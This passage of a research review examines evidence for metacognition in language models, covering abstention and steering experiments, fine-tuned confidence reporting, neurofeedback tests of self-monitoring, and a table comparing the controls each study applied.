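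To check whether steering changed more than Gemma's tendency to abstain, the researchers could leave out the abstention option, rescale the other four probabilities to add up to 1, and see whether steering made Gemma favor one answer more strongly over the other three. They could also build the steering vector from Phase 1, when abstaining wasn't an option, and test it in Phase 2.

Another of their results is a reason to suspect that the vector carried more than confidence. They recorded Gemma's activations in Phase 1, just before it answered, and used them to predict its later abstentions. Even after they accounted for its token probabilities and stated confidence, the prediction rated abstention as more likely for a question Gemma abstained on than for one it answered 77 percent of the time. Information about whether the answer was right didn't help explain this. Kumaran and colleagues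 leave open what the remaining signal is. It could be a kind of doubt that neither measure captured, or a disposition to be cautious about certain questions.

### Following an instructed cutoff

In Phase 4, the prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated cutoff, which varied from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o abstained more as the cutoff rose. The cutoff and GPT-4o's Phase 1 confidence affected its choices about equally (standardized effects of 1.03 and 1.09), while difficulty and question content had little influence.

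The models differed in how accurately they followed the instruction. If a model followed it exactly and was 80 percent confident, it would switch from answering to abstaining at a cutoff of 80 percent. The last column of the table gives the cutoff at which each model abstained half the time when it was 80 percent confident.

| Model | Abstained in Phase 2 | Confidence at which it abstained half the time in Phase 2 | Cutoff at which it abstained half the time in Phase 4, if 80% confident |
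|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |

When the instruction was worded as it was for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5 percent of the time at cutoffs below 80 percent. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of it and picked one that made Gemma abstain every time at a cutoff of 100 percent. Because they selected for sensitivity to the cutoff, the cutoff's effect on Gemma's abstentions is weaker evidence than the effect of Gemma's own confidence.

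Phase 4 comes closest of these experiments to changing the stakes, but the prompt stated the cutoff directly and gave the model no payoffs to weigh. A higher cutoff, like a larger penalty, might simply strengthen the general tendency to abstain. The equation the researchers fitted to the models' choices is equally consistent with that explanation.

They also found that the cutoff changed the answers' token probabilities. Confidence measured during Phase 4 already reflected the instruction, so they relied on the Phase 1 figures instead. A credence about who won a prize shouldn't fall because the standard for answering has risen, so token probabilities measured alongside an option to abstain are a poor measure of credence. The steering vector came from trials with that option.

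The models' stated confidence provides some evidence of a state that affects more than one response. After Phase 1, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be right, on a scale of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did. But in all four models, the ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

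Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models use partly separate processes to produce answers and to evaluate them. But because the ratings were less accurate, their link with abstention may have little to do with whether the answers are correct. The models may have learned which kinds of questions call for caution, and this could influence both the ratings and abstention.

### Does trained confidence carry over?

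Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B themselves, so they knew exactly which confidence training they had added. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the most common one appeared. They converted that share into the accuracy usually associated with it, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence.

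GPT-4.1-mini's confidence reports became much more accurate on new questions from the training subjects. In grade-school mathematics, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The chance that it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one rose from 53 to 76 percent. It didn't get significantly more questions right, so the training had improved its confidence reports rather than its knowledge.

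Both models also improved, though by less, on medicine, law and common misconceptions, which the confidence training hadn't covered. This means they hadn't only memorized a confidence level for each kind of training question, but generalized learning could still explain the improvement.

Steyvers and colleagues also gave the model a second task, in which it saw two questions and had to pick the one it was more likely to get right. They reasoned that skills should carry over between this task and rating confidence if both draw on the same internal signal. But training on either task alone didn't reliably improve performance on the other. Only training on both produced broader gains.

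The failure is evidence that the training taught ways of responding more than a general ability to assess knowledge, and weaker evidence that the models lack a shared signal. A person who learns to express doubt as a percentage won't necessarily get better at judging which of two answers they doubt more.

According to Liu and colleagues, Cash and others found that language models were largely overconfident and, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had performed. The models therefore showed little sign of the learning predicted by metacognitive judgment, the most demanding of the four hypotheses about animals.

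### Can a model monitor its own activations?

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), by Li Ji-An and colleagues, tested for self-monitoring without using confidence. The method comes from neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a signal derived from it. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read one feature from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence described something morally good. They showed the model sentences with the classifier's labels and tested whether it could predict the labels of new ones. In another task, the model had to write a sentence that would receive a given label.

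According to Liu and colleagues, models could often report their activations more accurately than chance and could sometimes control them. They could do so for only a small part of what their activations represent, and they did better with features that had a clear meaning and with more examples.

But any reader can see what the sentences are about. If those with one label are about kindness, a model can label or write others accordingly without using any information about its own activations. The wording is a visible cue, like pixel density in the early monkey experiments.

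Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues removed that cue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026). They told the model to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and try to raise a score, without explaining what would raise it. The score came from a classifier that measured a feature, such as positive feeling, in the model's activations. Since the words had to stay the same, the model could raise its score only by changing how it processed them.

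Four Llama and Qwen models didn't manage this reliably. In one set of sessions, the classifier's reading became more positive whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. Some differences in other settings were statistically significant but small and inconsistent.

This undermines the earlier evidence for control, but it doesn't show that models can't monitor themselves. Learning to change an unnamed feature is hard when the only feedback is a single number, and Ji-An and colleagues note that neurofeedback experiments in neuroscience typically last hours or days. The task also tests whether a model can control its activations, while abstaining well requires only that it use information about its chance of being right.

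*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used a more direct test with Gemma and Llama models. Altering activations related to a model's beliefs also changed its reports about those beliefs, which the paper calls preliminary evidence of monitoring. The result shows that the reports depend on the altered states. But changing a model's beliefs should also change what it says about the world, so the result doesn't show that the model represents the belief as its own.

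Comparing the model with an outside observer can help here, as it did for the psychologist and her friend. Aoki and colleagues describe a language model that seemed able to report its own temperature setting. Song and others then found that it was judging by the style of its text. It reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, and another model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

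### Which controls have researchers applied?

Newer models have since succeeded all those tested in these studies. The most recent in Ackerman's study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, and the others include Grok 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3 and several versions of Gemini. Ackerman found that later models generally did better, which suggests current ones might do better still. But GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both did worse than expected from that trend.

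There is also little evidence about models that reason at length before answering. Kumaran and colleagues deliberately excluded them. Ackerman's study included reasoning models, but they ended up so certain of their answers that entropy varied too little to reveal much.

The table applies the seven requirements to each study. The last column covers the neurofeedback experiments, which had no option to abstain.

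| Control | Ackerman, Delegate Game | Kumaran and colleagues | Steyvers and colleagues | Neurofeedback studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues held constant or measured | Passed by many models, with weak effects | Passed for the cues measured | Not tried | Not controlled by Ji-An; controlled by Aoki, and models failed |
| Subject without confidence training | Training history unknown | Training history unknown | Partly passed: smaller gains in subjects left out of the added training | Does not apply |
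| No feedback on the model's own answers | Applied and passed | Applied and passed | Applied only at testing, after confidence training | Not applied: labels or scores are part of the method |
| Choice separated from the answer | Passed by selected models, with a smaller effect | Not tried: abstaining competed directly with the answers | Applied in the comparison task, which improved with training | Does not apply |
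| New subjects and new ways of responding | Mixed: few models succeeded on all four question sets | Partly passed: stated confidence also predicted abstention | Partly passed for subjects, failed for responses | Not tried with abstention |
| Payoffs changed by instruction | Partly passed: more delegation to better teammates, with strong biases | Cutoffs changed instead; passed, but Gemma needed new wording | Not tried | Does not apply |
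| Activations altered and several decisions tested | Not tried | One decision tested; confidence not separated from a tendency to abstain | Not tried | Reports changed in the 2026 belief study, which leaves other decisions open |
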